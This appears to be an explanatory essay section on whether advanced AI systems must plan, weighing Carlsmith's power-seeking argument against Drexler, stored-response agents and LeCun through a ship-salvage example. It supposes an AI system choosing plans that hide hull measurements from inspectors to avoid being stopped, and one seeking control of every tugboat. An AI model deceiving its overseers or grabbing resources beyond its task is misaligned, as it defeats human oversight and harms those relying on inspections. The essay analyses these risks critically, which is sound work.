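Carlsmith cautions that many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to require planning. Even preparing for the future may not require it, since squirrels bury nuts for the winter apparently without thinking about winter. Specialised systems may do most of the work in an automated economy, as specialised workers do in a factory, and fear of power-seeking might lead developers to prefer designs that don't plan. Carlsmith also thinks that arguments of the form "humans do this task using this ability, so an AI will need the ability too" have a poor record. In 2021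 it was unclear whether AI systems planned when they played the strategy game StarCraft or wrote complex code, though someone might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed with little broad understanding of what was going on, which someone might have expected driving to require.

This record should lower our confidence that the salvage task requires planning, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a system without an obvious planner may still plan internally. Leela's chess network, for instance, turned out to look ahead. We can conclude from a system's success that a task doesn't require planning only if we know that the system doesn't plan, and Carlsmith calls that an open question for the system that plays StarCraft.

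The salvage task is also a harder case than his examples. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, could play a huge number of practice games, and squirrels have had millions of winters for evolution to select the right behaviour. The salvage system has one ship and no rehearsal, so it has to get the order of work right using what it learned elsewhere. If only planners can do that, the planning part of Carlsmith's argument holds wherever people want such tasks done. He writes that he would take "substantial" comfort from learning that planners with strategic awareness have no special advantage on the tasks we want AI to do.

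### Planning by many systems together

The engineer and writer Eric Drexler gave the best-known alternative in "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019). He proposed that general intelligence could take the form of *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and some would develop new services as people needed them. Together, these systems could do almost anything, including improving AI technology, without including any agent with long-term goals of its own.

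For the salvage, one service could simulate stresses in the hull, another suggest lifting schedules and a third forecast the weather. Each would finish its job and stop. The weather service only turns measurements into a forecast, so it has no use for more power. If AI develops this way, the argument for instrumental goals hardly applies to most of the individual systems.

The argument for instrumental goals may still apply to a combination of systems. Carlsmith gives the example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning with four systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that should have high predicted earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together the four systems plan to make money ethically, although none of them has that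 goal individually.

Suppose a similar set of systems runs the salvage, and the harbour authority can stop the work if it finds a crack in the hull. The generator produces 1,000 plans, 20 of which involve hiding measurements from the inspectors. These 20 score highest because the authority does not interrupt the work. If the legal checker has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each one, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets through. If one does, the combined system will choose a plan to deceive the inspectors, although no part of it has the goal of avoiding them. The selection works as it does inside a single planner. One advantage of using separate systems is that people can read the plans passed between them and improve the checker without retraining everything else.

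Drexler's picture also depends on developers preferring a collection of narrow services. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments are about whether anyone needs self-improving agents or agents with unlimited goals, and that his own argument requires neither. Since 2019, the leading companies have mostly built general models and given them many jobs, which fits Carlsmith's point about available techniques better than it fits Drexler's picture. But people often use these models much as Drexler described, for one limited task at a time.

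AI could also write plans for people to carry out. Carlsmith doesn't count a system as an agentic planner merely because it produces a plan, such as a requested business plan. The system has to use plans to choose its own outputs in pursuit of an objective. A text predictor could write a sensible salvage plan by continuing the document as an expert would. The plan might recommend gaining control of every tugboat in the port because that would help. The document would then contain the instrumental reasoning, and the company's managers would decide whether to act on it.

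Requiring managers to approve the plan is a real safeguard if they understand it and can refuse it. It is much weaker if the plan has 2,000 steps and they approve each one because the last hundred went well. Carlsmith points out that if the person's part doesn't meaningfully constrain the overall system, it may not matter whether a person or a machine does it. He also expects pressure to automate more of the work as people become the slowest part of the process. Drexler is more optimistic and argues that human oversight need not slow progress much.

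In both arrangements, either the combined system or the AI and the managers together still plan the salvage. The arrangements are therefore evidence against the claim that a single general agent must be able to plan, but not against the claim that someone or something must. For the argument about power, they change where to look for the objective and who can interrupt the process.

### Stored responses that cover enough cases

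A more radical view is that an agent doesn't need to plan if training has already prepared enough responses. The forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum of agents, from "glorified look-up tables", whose whole policy is fixed before anyone uses them, to ideal agents that model their environment and adapt to it.

A literal table would not help with the ship, because the right steps depend on facts about this particular wreck. But stored responses can be general rules, and an AI trained on engineering manuals and accident reports would have learned many of them, including rules for pumping, cutting and lifting that apply to new wrecks. The system can also correct some mistakes as it goes, as language models do on long software tasks.

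The difficulty is that sound rules can interact badly. Suppose the normal practice is to empty the forward tanks first, and also to cut away damaged plates near the middle. On this ship, emptying the forward tanks lifts the bow and strains the hull exactly where the plates are missing. Nothing looks wrong until the hull breaks, so a system that only reacts to familiar cues would find out too late, unless its training happened to include a similar combination.

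It could avoid this with a different kind of stored rule: "Before any step that can't be undone, list the alternatives, predict what each would lead to, and compare them." But a system that can follow this rule can plan. So the view that stored responses are enough is most convincing when they include a method of planning, and then it no longer contradicts the claim that a general agent must be able to plan.

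If ordinary stored rules were enough for tasks like this one, the argument for instrumental goals would be much weaker. The system might still ask for more tugboats out of habit, because salvage crews usually want them. But it would be unlikely to invent a new way to keep inspectors off the ship, because none of its rules would cover that.

### LeCun's case for a built-in planner

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further than Carlsmith, arguing that human-level AI must be able to plan with a world model and that engineers have to design it to do so. In his 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he describes an agent in which one module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the outcome, and a cost module scores that outcome. The agent adjusts the sequence to lower the predicted cost before acting.

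LeCun's design also has a fast mode that reacts directly, without planning. The agent can train this mode to imitate its own plans, so that a skill becomes automatic with practice. For long tasks, he proposes planning at several levels of detail. The salvage system would first use a rough model to choose between lifting the ship whole and lifting it in two pieces, and later work out the position of each cable. The world model predicts abstract features of the future and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact shape of every wave.

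He has kept this position as language models have improved. He argues that they produce one token at a time with a fixed amount of computation per token, and that a system should instead search for an output that meets its objective. In 2025 he and colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms used it to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. At the end of that year he left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops such systems.

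V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a built-in planner can work with a learned model, although moving a cup across a table is much simpler than raising a ship. It is not evidence that planning has to be built in. The DRC learned a limited form of planning from reward, with no separate parts for predicting and evaluating. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the formal planning problems than the best classical planner did, although the problems included a complete description of what every action does. LeCun could reply that the salvage system gets no such description and has to predict how a rusty hull will behave. That is a good reason to want an accurate physical model, but a language model could write and run a simulation of the hull, so it doesn't follow that the planner has to be part of the architecture.

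LeCun's proposed agent would search for whatever actions best meet its objective, which makes it the clearest case of the planner that Carlsmith worries about. LeCun doubts that such systems would seek power. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and that AI need not have it. He also proposes building guardrails into the objective, so that the agent rejects plans that would hurt people. But Carlsmith's argument about instrumental goals doesn't need an inborn drive, because a plan that avoids interruption can score higher on many ordinary objectives. The guardrails would have to rule out hiding measurements from inspectors as well as more obvious kinds of harm.

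If LeCun is right that planning must be designed in, developers will know which systems have it, and they can inspect the objective or decide not to build the planner. If planning can also arise from training on reward or text, a system built without a planner may still plan, and developers will have to examine the trained system to find out.
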